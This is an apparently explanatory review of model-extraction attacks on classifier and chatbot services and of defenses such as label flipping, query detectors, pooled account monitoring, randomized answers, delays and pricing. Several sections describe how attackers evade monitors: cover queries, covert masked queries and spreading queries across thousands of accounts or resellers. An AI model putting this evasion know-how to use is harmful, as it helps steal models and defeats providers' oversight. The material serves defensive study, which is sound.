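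Even a break-even exchange rate of 1 is better than the roughly 0.1 to 0.5 that the random flips on graph neural networks achieved against the more careful attack. Ullah and Khojasteh explain that their flips are systematic. The wrong class depends on the image and on the proxy, so the clone learns the errors as if they were part of the task. Errors drawn evenly from all classes have no pattern to learn, so a clone can largely average them out. A clone that learns the served labels, including the wrong ones, should lose about as much accuracy as the service does.

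The same relaxation looks far more attractive against an attacker who insists on using the probabilities. With the limit lifted for 10% of CIFAR-100 inputs, the soft-label clone's accuracy fell to 25.9%, while honest users lost 6.4 points of accuracy. The original defense, with no limit on any input, would have had to lower honest users' accuracy by 32.8 points to bring a clone down that far. Ullah and Khojasteh describe this as a roughly fivefold better trade-off, and they found the same advantage on CIFAR-10.

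That figure compares how much accuracy honest users lose under two defenses, so it doesn't mean that the clone lost five points for each point they lost. Most of the clone's loss required no flips, because ADS-C had already brought the soft-label clone down to 30.0% without changing a label. The flips lowered the clone's accuracy by another 4.1 points and benign accuracy by 6.4, so the clone lost only 0.64 points for each point honest users lost. An attacker who switched to hard labels would have had a 38.5% clone instead of a 25.9% one.

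Mazeika and colleagues had also seen attackers benefit from training only on the top label of each answer. Their defense alters the probabilities to steer the clone's training in a useless direction. Clones trained on the top label alone had a higher error when the defense was mild, but they lost less accuracy as it became more aggressive.

#### How far these rates can be trusted

Ullah and Khojasteh tested one attack, in which the attacker trained a single type of small network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and took no precautions against wrong labels. A more careful attacker might well lose less. If the service chooses separately for each altered copy of an image, an attacker could also vote over the labels for a few copies, as with other fixed noise, and bring the clone back toward the floor.

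An attacker might be able to make up the 8.5 points by sending more images, but the experiment doesn't show how many more, because the query budget was fixed at 50,000. The hard-label rates come from images only 32 pixels wide, and Ullah and Khojasteh leave large commercial models and newer architectures to future work.

The choice of query images probably matters most. The attacker had the target's own training images, which look like honest traffic to any detector, so the flips could not fall more heavily on the attacker than on customers. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the attacker instead used images from other collections. One of the defenses, Adaptive Misinformation, gives wrong answers to queries that look unusual, so its wrong answers fell more heavily on the attacker. It was the only defense they tested that pushed the basic label-only clone below the scores in the table above.

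| Task | Benign accuracy loss | Label-only clone's loss | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 objects | 1.5 points | 5.3 points | 3.5 |
| 200 bird species | 1.0 points | 21.8 points | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 points | 2.7 points | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points | 2.5 |

All four rates are well above those for ADS-C's flips. They depend on the attacker having only unfamiliar images and on customers sending pictures like those in the test set.

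### Flipping only the least certain inputs

If an owner must return some wrong labels, changing the ones the model is least sure of would seem to do honest users the least harm. Many of those labels are already wrong, and a flip sometimes corrects them. Among the misclassified images that such a defense flipped, the true class was the model's second choice 68% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 33% of the time on CIFAR-100.

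Ullah and Khojasteh tried this by setting a minimum strength of 0.05 for every input, which is enough to flip the label only for inputs closest to a tie. They did so because ADS-C's guarantee leaves nearly tied inputs undistorted, which lets an attacker who understands the defense pick them out and trust their probabilities. The minimum strength removed nearly all of these undistorted answers. Honest users lost 0.30 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10.

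The flips had no measurable effect on attackers who used hard labels. Their clones scored 46.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.0% without the flips, and 81.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.6%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. A label-only service has no probabilities to disguise, so its owner would give up a fraction of a point of accuracy for no measurable benefit.

Larger flips of the same kind also had little effect on the clone. When Ullah and Khojasteh applied the full strength to the least certain CIFAR-100 inputs, honest users lost 6.0 points, and the soft-label clone fell only 0.8 points below the level that ADS-C reaches with no loss to honest users. Flipping randomly selected inputs had lowered the clone by 4.1 points for about the same loss to honest users. Ullah and Khojasteh had expected flips on uncertain inputs to hurt the clone more, because they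 distorted the probabilities about twice as much. They conclude that answers near the decision boundary contain little that is useful for training a clone, so spoiling them does it little harm.

A simpler explanation for the hard-label attacker's result is that few of its queries got flipped labels. Ullah and Khojasteh also tested a minimum strength of 0.2, and the CIFAR-100 clone again did no worse, scoring 47.3%. They report that this strength changes the label of more than 5% of the CIFAR-100 test images, which stand in for honest queries, but that at most 0.2% of the attacker's queries got wrong labels. This is probably because the target had trained on the attacker's images and was confident about nearly all of them. Honest customers with new photographs were much more likely than the attacker to submit an image the target was unsure about, and so to get a wrong answer. An attacker without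 the training data would presumably get more flipped labels, since a model is usually less sure of images it hasn't seen.

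## Whether hostile queries can be told from honest ones

In the previous section's tests, Adaptive Misinformation reduced honest users' accuracy only a little relative to the damage it did to the attackers' copies, probably because the attackers sent unfamiliar images. A defense can achieve this on a label-only service only if hostile queries differ from honest ones, and the size of the difference limits how well any detector can tell them apart.

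### A limit on every detector

For any set of inputs, the share of hostile queries that fall in it may differ from the share of honest queries that do. The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 if every input makes up the same share of both groups, and 1 if the groups have no inputs in common.

The inputs that a detector flags are one such set, so

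share of attack queries flagged − share of honest queries flagged ≤ total variation distance.

This holds for every detector, however sophisticated. Suppose a dog-breed service receives three kinds of pictures:

| Kind of picture | Honest queries | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs of dogs | 70% | 20% |
| Blurred photographs of dogs | 25% | 30% |
| Other animals | 5% | 50% |

Blurred dogs make up a share of the attacker's queries that is 5 points higher than their share of honest queries, and for other animals the difference is 45 points. The distance is therefore 0.50, if pictures of the same kind are otherwise alike. A detector that flags only other animals catches 50% of the attack and flags 5% of honest queries, a gap of 45 points. One that also flags blurred dogs catches 80% of the attack and flags 30% of honest queries, a gap of 50 points, which is the largest any rule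 can produce.

An owner who wants to spoil 95% of this attacker's queries must therefore flag at least 45% of honest ones. If the distance were zero, the detector would flag both groups at the same rate, and the owner would again be flipping labels regardless of who asked.

### Evidence that attackers' queries differ

Adaptive Misinformation relies on classifiers being less confident about the substitute images an attacker sends. Tests of confidence detectors give a minimum for the distance between hostile and honest queries. Mei and colleagues' confidence threshold flagged 95% of clothing pictures and 5% of genuine digits, so the distance between those two groups is at least 0.90. For CIFAR-100 images sent to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the minimum is 0.60 if honest customers send test images, but 0.37 if they send photographs from STL-10.

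The true distance can be much larger than such a minimum, because the detector may be poor. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, sent images of random noise to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which gave 59% of them a top probability above 90%. A detector with that threshold would catch the other 41%, while flagging 4.7% of honest images. They then softened the probabilities by halving the scores from which the classifier computes them. Almost no noise now passed the threshold, and the share of honest images flagged rose to 15.9%. The first detector shows a distance of at least 0.36, and the second shows at least 0.84 for the same two groups of images. (The second is still an expensive detector. Giving false answers to everything it flagged lowered the service's accuracy from 95.5% to 84.1%.)

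Attackers who lack realistic inputs can't easily avoid unusual ones. In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues gave false but consistent answers to all low-confidence queries. Attackers who had few genuine images and added substitutes then did about as well as they would have with the genuine images alone, or worse. The effect was weaker on a language task, where the substitute sentences shared many common words with the real ones and the classifier was often confident about them too.

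An attacker's choice of queries can also reveal the attack. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes an early detector for attacks on decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of simple tests. These attacks send queries close to the decision boundary, so the detector tracked the share of a customer's queries that fell within a margin around it. The share at the end of an honest query sequence was at most 0.2 on every dataset.

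An attacker can lower the share of its queries that look suspicious by adding harmless cover queries. One of the attacks tested in *Fraternal Twins* used 40 of them for each real query. If the cover queries look exactly like honest traffic, only one query in 41 can reveal the attacker, and the distance per query falls to at most 0.024. But the attacker then has to send 41 times as many queries. So even a detector that can be evaded may greatly increase the number of queries an attacker needs, as long as copying the model requires unusual queries.

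### When the attacker has the right kind of data

Many attackers don't need unusual queries. Shafran and colleagues gave an attacker part of the target's training data, without the labels, and had the target label it. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 95.5% | 83.6% |
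| Clone from 10% of the training data | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Clone from 50% of the training data | 92.1% | 81.9% |

These attackers saw full probabilities, but clones trained on hard labels did almost as well. When an attacker already had half of the CIFAR-10 training images, adding queries from other sources improved the clone by at most 1.4 points.

A clone's accuracy can depend heavily on how many genuine images the attacker has and on what the attacker substitutes for the rest. In one comparison, two attackers saw only the labels the classifier predicted. Each sent as many queries as there were images in the CIFAR-10 training set, using random noise in place of the genuine images they lacked. The attacker with 1% of the genuine images got a clone with 26.4% accuracy, and the one with 10% got 81.3%. When photographs of house numbers replaced the noise, 1% of the genuine images was enough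 for 68.1%.

An attacker who sends only in-distribution images reduces the distance between hostile and honest queries to roughly zero. Shafran and colleagues conclude that no defense can stop such an attacker without making the model less useful on the inputs it was built for. Ullah and Khojasteh also assume the attacker has in-distribution data, and note that this assumption rules out detection.

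A confidence detector does even worse if the attacker's queries are images from the target's own training data, because it will flag honest customers' new photographs more often than those queries.

#### What such an attacker saves

Shafran and colleagues consider the threat exaggerated, because an attacker with the right images has already done much of the owner's work. When they trained clones on the true labels instead of the target's answers, the results were nearly the same. The clones didn't learn any faster from the target's answers either, so this attacker is only using the service to get data labeled.

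Shafran and colleagues estimate that paying people to label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,400 at Amazon's rate of four cents each. A data-free attack with 20 million queries would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At $0.0001 per query, the price used earlier to calculate the cost of stealing a halfspace, the attack would cost $2,000 and save $400.

The attacker with genuine images saves a much larger share of the labeling bill. Labels for 5,000 images would cost $200 from people and 50 cents from the service. Preventing a $200 saving is hardly worthwhile for pictures of cats and trucks, especially if the defense lowers accuracy for honest customers. But if each label is a specialist's diagnosis, the saving on labels could be most of a model's value. Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a case where there may be no cheaper source of labels. The attacker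 who is hardest to detect therefore mainly threatens services whose labels are expensive to produce.

### Queries designed to look innocent

Some models are hard to learn from ordinary examples but easy to learn from carefully chosen queries. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) showed in *Covert Learning* that an attacker can sometimes disguise these queries. A detector can therefore miss them even where it would seem most useful, when the attacker has to ask something unusual.

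In their setting, a learner chooses inputs and gets their labels, while a monitor sees every query and answer. The learner must end up with a good model, and the monitor must learn nothing beyond what some random labeled examples would reveal. That is, a fast program given only random labeled examples must be able to forge a log of queries and answers that no fast test can distinguish from the real one. A monitor that accepts customers who send random inputs must therefore also accept this learner.

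Their method relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. A parity function picks out certain bits of an input and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Anyone with enough random inputs and their correct answers can work out which bits matter by solving a system of linear equations. If a few answers are wrong, no one knows a fast way to do this, and cryptographers base some encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

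The disguise is easiest to follow when the model is a parity function. Suppose the model returns the parity of the first and third of four bits, and the attacker wants the label of 1000 without querying that input.

1. The attacker asks for the labels of some random inputs. Two of them are 0110, with label 1, and 1011, with label 0.
2. The attacker secretly chooses these two and adds them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The result, 1101, is the mask.
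3. Adding the mask to 1000 gives 0101, which the attacker sends. The label is 0.
4. Parities add up in the same way as the inputs do, so the label of 1000 is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

The monitor never sees 1000. With only these steps, though, it could still solve linear equations to find which random inputs went into the mask. The attacker therefore also flips a few random bits of each mask, which makes some of the recovered labels wrong but leaves the monitor with a noisy parity problem to solve. The full method uses long inputs and combines many of them.

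For decision trees, the attacker can't recover each label this way, but can use all the answers together to find which small groups of bits are strongly related to the label, and build a model from those groups.

The masked queries may differ substantially from truly random ones in total variation distance, but no fast detector can tell the two apart if the noisy parity problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

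Canetti and Karchmer's result for decision trees covers yes-or-no functions of n bits that a tree of size polynomial in n can compute. It assumes that the noisy parity problem is hard even for algorithms allowed somewhat more than polynomial time, and that ordinary inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. Random bits sent to a photo service would look like noise, and a detector would easily catch them.

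### What watching queries can guarantee

In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer used this attack to prove a general limit on defenses meant to detect copying from the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defense is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches hostile clients and prevents them from copying the model. Under the same assumption about noisy parities, no efficient defense that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance, without knowing how the defense works.

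Karchmer also extended covert learning to some cases where the input bits are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, but only for functions that depend on very few bits, their number growing with the logarithm of n. None of these results covers photographs, in which neighboring pixels are closely related.

The same paper also proves that a defense prevents copying if it is both complete and sound and the model is hard to learn from random examples. A client who gets past such a defense can learn only about as much as an honest client would from ordinary queries, which by assumption isn't enough to rebuild the model. The model has to be hard to learn on average, not only in rare worst cases.

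Most commercial classifiers can probably be learned from ordinary queries. Their owners trained them on labeled examples, so anyone with enough similar inputs and the service's labels can presumably do the same. Shafran and colleagues' attacker did this with 5,000 images and got a 79% clone. Canetti and Karchmer point out that covert learning also presupposes a model that is hard to learn from ordinary queries, because otherwise an attacker has no reason to disguise special ones. Provable protection is therefore possible only for models that are hard to learn this way and that no covert attack can copy. Small decision trees with random inputs can be copied covertly, and most photo classifiers are probably too easy to learn from ordinary queries.

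### Defending without a detector

*MISLEADER* criticizes the assumption that attackers send unusual inputs, and its defense doesn't try to identify attackers. The owner trains a replacement for the original model to agree with it on honest inputs and to make a clone trained on the replacement's answers perform badly. During training, the owner simulates an attacker's queries with altered copies of the available data, so these queries needn't come from a different dataset. The service then answers with an ensemble of models that have different architectures.

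This defense flags nobody, so it doesn't single out a customer with an unusual camera for false answers. But every customer depends on the replacement being as accurate as the original.

When a service returns only labels, harming an attacker's clone conflicts with preserving honest customers' labels if the attacker sends inputs like theirs. The replacement model can harm the clone only by changing some of the original model's labels, and customers who send similar inputs will get the changed labels too. If the attacker sends synthetic images or images from another domain, the replacement can change many labels for inputs that few customers will ever send.

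### Attacks spread over many accounts

Judging many queries together helps a detector because small differences accumulate. If the distance for a single query is t and the queries are independent, the distance for a batch of n is at most 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. With t at 0.01 and six queries, the share of attackers flagged can exceed the share of honest users flagged by at most 6 percentage points. With 670 queries, the limit is 99.9 points. An attacker can undo this advantage by sending fewer queries from each account.

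Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes copying spread across many accounts. Three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying queries with ordinary customers' requests, according to AI News. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

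Claude is a language model that returns text, so its exchanges reveal much more than a class label does. Copying a classifier can take far fewer queries, which makes splitting them across accounts even more effective. An attack of 50,000 queries spread over 24,000 accounts would need about two from each. At that rate AMAO would never flip a label, since it answers about the first third of each group of 16 correctly, and D-ADD's windows would be filled almost entirely with its own training images. DAWN's lists of planted errors would be far too short to prove anything.

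Anthropic detected the campaigns and said that the prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus (The Hacker News, 2026). Each query in an attack may look plausible by itself, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a whole window of traffic with normal traffic.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* tested pooled detection on real chatbot conversations. The simulated attacker controlled 50 accounts, each about as active as a typical user's. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught at most 1% of the simulated attacks. Monitors that looked for groups of accounts whose topics were unusual when taken together caught 86% to 100% of the attacks that used a standard set of mathematics problems, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

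The attacker's accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in these tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, no monitor detected the attacker reliably without raising too many false alarms. Pooled monitors also raised false alarms in 87% to 100% of weeks when a simulated honest customer ran a standard mathematics test from ten accounts.

A theorem in the same study shows why such mistakes are hard to avoid. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, a group of honest users behaves exactly as the attacker's accounts would. A monitor reacts to this group as it would to a real campaign, so its false-alarm rate is at least π times its chance of catching a real campaign. If the owner limits false alarms to a share α of weeks, that chance is at most α/π. For example, if such a group is present in 10% of weeks and the limit on false alarms is 1%, the monitor would miss at least nine campaigns in ten.

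In these experiments, campaigns that escaped every detector raised a small model's mathematics score by at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did, because the attacker had too few prompts that were both useful and natural. A company that resells access doesn't have this shortage, since it can forward its customers' requests and keep the answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* cites a relay that Anthropic reported. Its operators used 5,380 accounts to forward nearly 300,000 requests from their customers over ten days, so each account sent only about six a day. If the relayed requests are just like those of direct customers, no monitor that uses only queries can tell them apart.

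The study also proposes that the provider test a suspected group of accounts by slowing it down at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that shifted its work. It also raised a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs with an honest team that had backup accounts. Any honest customers in a suspected group got slower service during the test.

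## Whether a boundary can be hidden without wrong answers to legitimate queries

An attacker whose queries look like those of honest customers gets the same answers they do. If the attacker can make enough queries and the model isn't too hard to learn from examples, the owner can't choose answers that serve honest customers well while revealing little about the decision boundary for the inputs customers actually send.

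### A copy of the service is as accurate as the service

The argument in this part is original, although published theorems prove special cases of it. It assumes that the attacker can send the same kinds of inputs as honest customers, in the same proportions, and that the service treats both groups alike.

If the service always returns the model's own label for such inputs, the attacker can train the same clone as without a defense, as with the hard-label floor. However the owner handles other inputs, it doesn't affect this attacker, who never sends them.

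Suppose instead that the owner changes the label on a share e of honest queries. The attacker can't see the original labels but can copy the service, including its errors. A perfect copy would be as accurate as the service and would differ from the original model on the same share e of honest queries. An imperfect copy that disagrees with the service on a share s of inputs disagrees with the original on at most e + s, because wherever the copy and the original differ, the service must differ from one of them. More queries shrink s, so with enough of them the copy can lose no more accuracy than honest users do. The exchange rate therefore can't stay above 1 against an attacker who copies the service well.

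Even if the service randomizes its answers, an attacker can estimate how often it gives each label for each kind of input. A clone that draws its labels at the same rates will be wrong as often as the service is.

The argument depends on more queries producing a better copy. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove this for any family of classifiers that the owner can learn efficiently from examples. The labels that the attacker collects come from a member of the family, so at least one member fits them without error, which may not be true of the owner's training data. The attacker can therefore run the owner's learning method on those labels and get as close to the classifier as necessary. The theorem also covers a defended service if its altered labels come from such a family, as they do when the owner only shifts a boundary.

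*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) includes a theorem on how fast a clone approaches the original for two-class classifiers with a flat boundary. The theorem applies when the service returns only labels and the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as honest ones. With no defense, the share of inputs on which the clone disagrees with the original shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. If the owner flips answers at random at a constant rate below 1/2, the disagreement still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but with a larger constant. If the owner shifts the boundary, the disagreement stops shrinking at a level proportional to the share of answers that the shift changes.

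### An example with one number

Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" from 0.50 upward and "no" below. Its answers are always correct, and honest queries are spread evenly over the range.

The owner could move the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55. Customers with numbers between 0.50 and 0.55 then get wrong answers, so benign accuracy falls by 5 points. An attacker can still find the new threshold by binary search, querying the middle of the remaining range each time. Ten queries narrow the range to less than 0.001, and the clone also loses 5 points because it copies the moved threshold.

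An attacker may already have some correctly labeled examples. Out of 100, about five would lie between 0.50 and 0.55 and contradict the service's answers, and the attacker could use those to move the threshold most of the way back.

Alternatively, the owner could answer by coin toss for inputs between 0.42 and 0.52. A tenth of customers get a coin toss and half of those get a wrong answer, so users again lose 5 points of accuracy. The attacker can detect this interval by sending the same number ten times. The ten answers always agree outside the interval but agree only once in 512 tries inside it. Two binary searches of ten steps each, with ten repeats per step, find both edges in about 200 queries. If the owner fixes the noise so that repeated queries get the same answer, the attacker can send ten neighboring numbers instead.

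The attacker doesn't know where in the interval the true threshold lies, so they guess the middle, 0.47. The clone is then wrong only between 0.47 and 0.50, and loses 3 points of accuracy. In general, coin tosses over an interval of width w reduce users' accuracy by w/2, and the middle is at most w/2 from any threshold inside the interval. The clone therefore can't lose more accuracy than users do.

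| What the service does | Benign accuracy loss | Attacker's threshold | Clone's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the threshold to 0.55 | 5 points | 0.55 | 5 points |
| Tosses a coin from 0.42 to 0.52 | 5 points | 0.47 | 3 points |
| Tosses a coin from 0.45 to 0.55 | 5 points | 0.50 | none |
| Tosses a coin from 0.50 to 0.60 | 5 points | 0.55 | 5 points |

The owner does best by putting the whole interval on one side of the true threshold. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, analyze this case for two-class services in general. They assume that another model of the same type gives the opposite label throughout the coin-toss region and the same label elsewhere. In the last row of the table, a threshold at 0.60 is such a model. It and the true threshold fit the served answers equally well, so an attacker who picks one of the two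 at random loses either nothing or 10 points, for an average of 5, the same as the users' loss.

Proposition 1 guarantees that voting works, but only where fewer than half of the answers are wrong, and an owner might also try to exploit that gap. Suppose the service is wrong 51% of the time between 0.50 and 0.60. Users lose 5.1 points, and an attacker who trusts the majority places the threshold at 0.60 and loses 10. But almost evenly split answers over a tenth of the range are a clear sign of a defense, and an attacker who notices them can guess 0.55 and lose only 5 points.

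### When the clone loses more or less than customers

An attacker with few queries can lose far more accuracy than honest users do. In the one-number example, suppose the owner leaves the threshold at 0.50 but also answers "yes" to numbers from 0.25 to 0.26. Users lose one point of accuracy. An attacker running a binary search queries 0.50 and then 0.25, gets "yes" both times, and continues below 0.25. Every later answer is "no", so the search settles on 0.25 and the clone loses 25 points.

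Another 100 random queries would reveal the mistake, because about 24 of the answers would differ from the clone's. The threshold that best fits those answers is close to 0.50, so the attacker could recover nearly all of the lost accuracy. The argument is therefore compatible with a measured exchange rate above 1. For example, label flips on CIFAR-100 had a rate of 1.35, but that attacker stopped at 50,000 queries.

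The query budget also mattered in published tests of boundary differential privacy, which randomizes answers near the decision boundary. In the tests that Xian and colleagues discuss, the service flipped labels there 48% of the time. After 1,000 queries, the clones agreed with the original model on about 62% of inputs, while the service agreed with it on about 90%. By 20,000 queries, both figures were near 80%. Xian and colleagues give no comparable figures for an undefended service, so some of the early gap may reflect how little data the clones had.

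An owner who knows how an attacker's model learns can mislead the attacker more systematically. Wang and colleagues built such a defense, called Order Disguise, for services that return numbers instead of labels, against attackers who fit polynomials. It adds small errors that make the answers look like those of a higher-degree polynomial. An attacker who uses a standard statistical criterion to choose the degree then picks one that is too high, and the clone performs badly on new inputs. As queries accumulate, the ratio of the clone's error to the users' error can grow without limit.

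The attacker could avoid this by choosing a different method. Wang and colleagues also prove that if an attacker predicts each value by averaging the answers for the nearest queried inputs, the clone's error is at most proportional to the users' error, whatever distortion the owner chooses. This holds when the model's output changes smoothly enough and the attacker sends enough queries. Order Disguise therefore works only if the owner guesses the attacker's method correctly.

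The clone can also lose less accuracy than customers do, as often happens under random flips. Vorobeychik and Li studied services that switch at random between classifiers. Suppose a two-class service uses a 95% accurate classifier for 70% of queries and a 91% accurate one for the rest. Customers get 93.8% accuracy. Where the two classifiers disagree, the more accurate one supplies most of the answers, so it fits the served labels best. An attacker with enough queries ends up with a copy of that classifier, which is 95% accurate and so better than the service itself.

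If the service uses each classifier half the time, customers get 93% accuracy, and the attacker can't tell from the answers which classifier is better. Copying one at random gives 93% on average. Using classifiers that differ more makes the attacker's choice riskier, but one of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so classifiers with these accuracies can disagree on at most 14% of inputs. In Vorobeychik and Li's spam-filter experiments, switching made copying harder when the owner had trained both classifiers on few examples. With more training data, both classifiers became more accurate and more alike, and switching helped less.

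### Drawing a new model for every query

*Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) presents a defense meant to escape this trade-off for two-class classifiers with a flat boundary. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe it, the owner learns a bell-shaped distribution of classifiers, chosen so that any classifier drawn from it predicts well. For each query, the service draws a new classifier and returns the label it predicts.

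Nearly all of these classifiers agree far from the boundary, so customers with clear cases almost always get the usual answer. Close to the boundary, the answer is almost random. This hinders attackers who use earlier answers to choose later queries, a method called active search, because their queries soon concentrate there. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reported no notable loss of accuracy for customers. Across 15 datasets, the error in the boundary that such attackers recovered was typically about ten times as large as with a single fixed classifier.

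Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed that the defense stops active search. They measured how often the served label differed from the original classifier's on the inputs that dimension coupling, their noise-tolerant attack, would send. The labels differed close to half the time on average, and neither majority voting nor dimension coupling can recover the boundary from answers that are wrong that often.

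Suppose the service in the one-number example draws a new threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 for each query, with all values equally likely. The drawn threshold is on average 0.025 away from the true threshold of 0.50, so customers lose 2.5 points. A binary search that asks once per step goes wrong inside the interval. But the share of "yes" answers rises steadily from 0% at 0.45 to 100% at 0.55, reaching 50% at exactly 0.50. An attacker who estimates these shares well enough recovers the true threshold, and the clone loses nothing.

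Chandrasekaran and colleagues defeated the defense by exploiting a similar symmetry in many dimensions. A flat boundary through the origin is fully determined by the direction perpendicular to it. Inputs on the side toward which this direction points get the label +1, and the others get −1. The attacker sends m random inputs x₁, x₂, … of length 1, receives the labels y₁, y₂, …, and computes

v = (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ) / m.

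Multiplying by −1 reverses an input, so most of the terms now point toward the positive side of the boundary. Their parts perpendicular to the true direction are equally likely to point either way, so they cancel out as m grows. The parts along the true direction don't cancel, because the labels are right more often than wrong, so the average v points approximately in the true direction. The attacker can also use the length of v to estimate how noisy the answers are and check whether the assumed noise level was too low.

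The attack works without determining whether any single label is right, but it is slow because the number of queries grows with 1/ε², where ε is the distance between the true direction and the estimate, both scaled to length 1. In the experiments, reaching an error of about 0.1 took up to 10,000 queries, and reaching 0.001 took about 10 million. At $0.0001 per query, these would cost up to $1 and about $1,000, respectively.

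This is a large slowdown for an attacker who needs great precision, compared with the 900 queries of the undefended attack on the digit classifier. But an attacker who wants a usable classifier may not need such precision. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, a clone with an error of 0.1 would disagree with the original on only about 3% of them. The share could be higher or lower on real data, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that this kind of error often has no direct relation to accuracy.

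Random inputs may also expose the attacker. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) criticizes an earlier attack because queries drawn at random from the whole input space are likely to be extreme outliers, which a detector can easily catch. An attacker who has ordinary inputs could avoid this problem by querying those instead and fitting a classifier to the answers. If the owner centers the distribution on the original classifier, no input gets a wrong label more than half the time, so the original still fits the answers best.

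### Inputs that honest customers never send

Wrong answers don't harm honest customers if the owner gives them only for inputs those customers never send. Suppose the service in the one-number example accepts numbers up to 10, but customers never send any above 1. The owner could answer at random above 1 without reducing anyone's accuracy. A clone trained on those answers would have low fidelity above 1 but be just as useful for the numbers customers care about. Wang and colleagues note that the owner's and the attacker's measures of success can disagree in this way when they cover different regions. A defense can then look strong to the owner even though the attacker has got what they wanted.

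Such wrong answers can still hinder attackers who have only synthetic or unfamiliar images, as targeted misinformation does. An attack that reconstructs a small network's weights also needs the network's real answers to unusual inputs, so answering those inputs randomly would probably disrupt it.

Deliberately wrong answers help less against an attacker who copies a model to practice fooling the service. This attacker has to fool the service as it actually responds, and a copy of the service reproduces its answers, including the wrong ones. Hiding the original model's boundary from this attacker matters mainly if the owner also uses the undefended model somewhere else.

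It is also hard to show that honest customers never send queries in a given region. If none of 10,000 honest queries fell there, the true share could still be as high as 0.03%, at the 95% confidence level. On a service with a million honest queries a day, that could mean up to 300 wrong answers daily.

### Models that examples cannot teach

A service can answer legitimate queries correctly and still hide its model's boundary if the model is too hard to learn from ordinary queries. Karchmer's security proof relies on this condition. For instance, a service might use a secret cryptographic key to check whether the code on a ticket is genuine. If the cryptography is sound, an attacker who had seen a million correctly labeled tickets still couldn't recognize a new forgery.

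The owner of that service knows the rule without having learned it from examples. But most owners trained their classifiers on examples, so Vorobeychik and Li's theorem suggests that an attacker can learn them that way too. Keeping the training method secret or using a very large model might make the attack harder, but it wouldn't make the boundary impossible to learn.

### Refusing, delaying and charging

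An owner can also avoid wrong answers by giving no answer. If the one-number service refuses to classify numbers between 0.45 and 0.55, nobody gets a wrong label, but a tenth of customers get no label. The refusals also make the attack easier. A single query shows whether a number lies in the interval, so the attacker can find both edges with 20 queries, instead of the 200 needed when the service answers by coin toss. The true threshold is the midpoint. An off-center interval would hide the threshold better, but a clone that used the midpoint would lose at most 5 percentage points of accuracy, while 10% of honest queries would go unanswered.

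*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* warns against returning "don't know" when a detector finds an attack, because the attacker can then use the service to test which queries the detector lets through. A wrong label reveals the detector less openly, but it is worse for an honest customer flagged by mistake, who would at least know from a refusal that they need another source.

Delaying answers slows customers down without making the answers less accurate. If every answer takes one second and each account must wait for one answer before sending the next query, an attack with 50,000 queries takes about 14 hours. A data-free attack with 10 million queries takes 116 days, but an attacker with 100 accounts can finish it in 28 hours. A customer with one photograph would hardly notice the delay, but an honest company that classifies millions of images would face the same wait as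 the attacker.

Raising the price per query also leaves the labels correct. At $0.0001 per query, 50,000 labels cost $5. Charging four cents per query, the price of a human label in the earlier CIFAR-10 estimate, would raise the total to $2,000 and remove the attacker's saving on labels. Honest customers would also pay 400 times as much.

In a test on hate-speech detection, Wang and colleagues assume that a query and a human label each cost one cent. They estimate that 1,000 queries, costing $10, were enough to train a clone with 90% of the original's performance, while the owner's training labels would have cost over $1,000. But at those prices, the attacker could also have paid people $10 to label the same 1,000 sentences. If human labels trained the clone equally well, as they roughly did in Shafran and colleagues' tests, the attacker would save no money by stealing the model.
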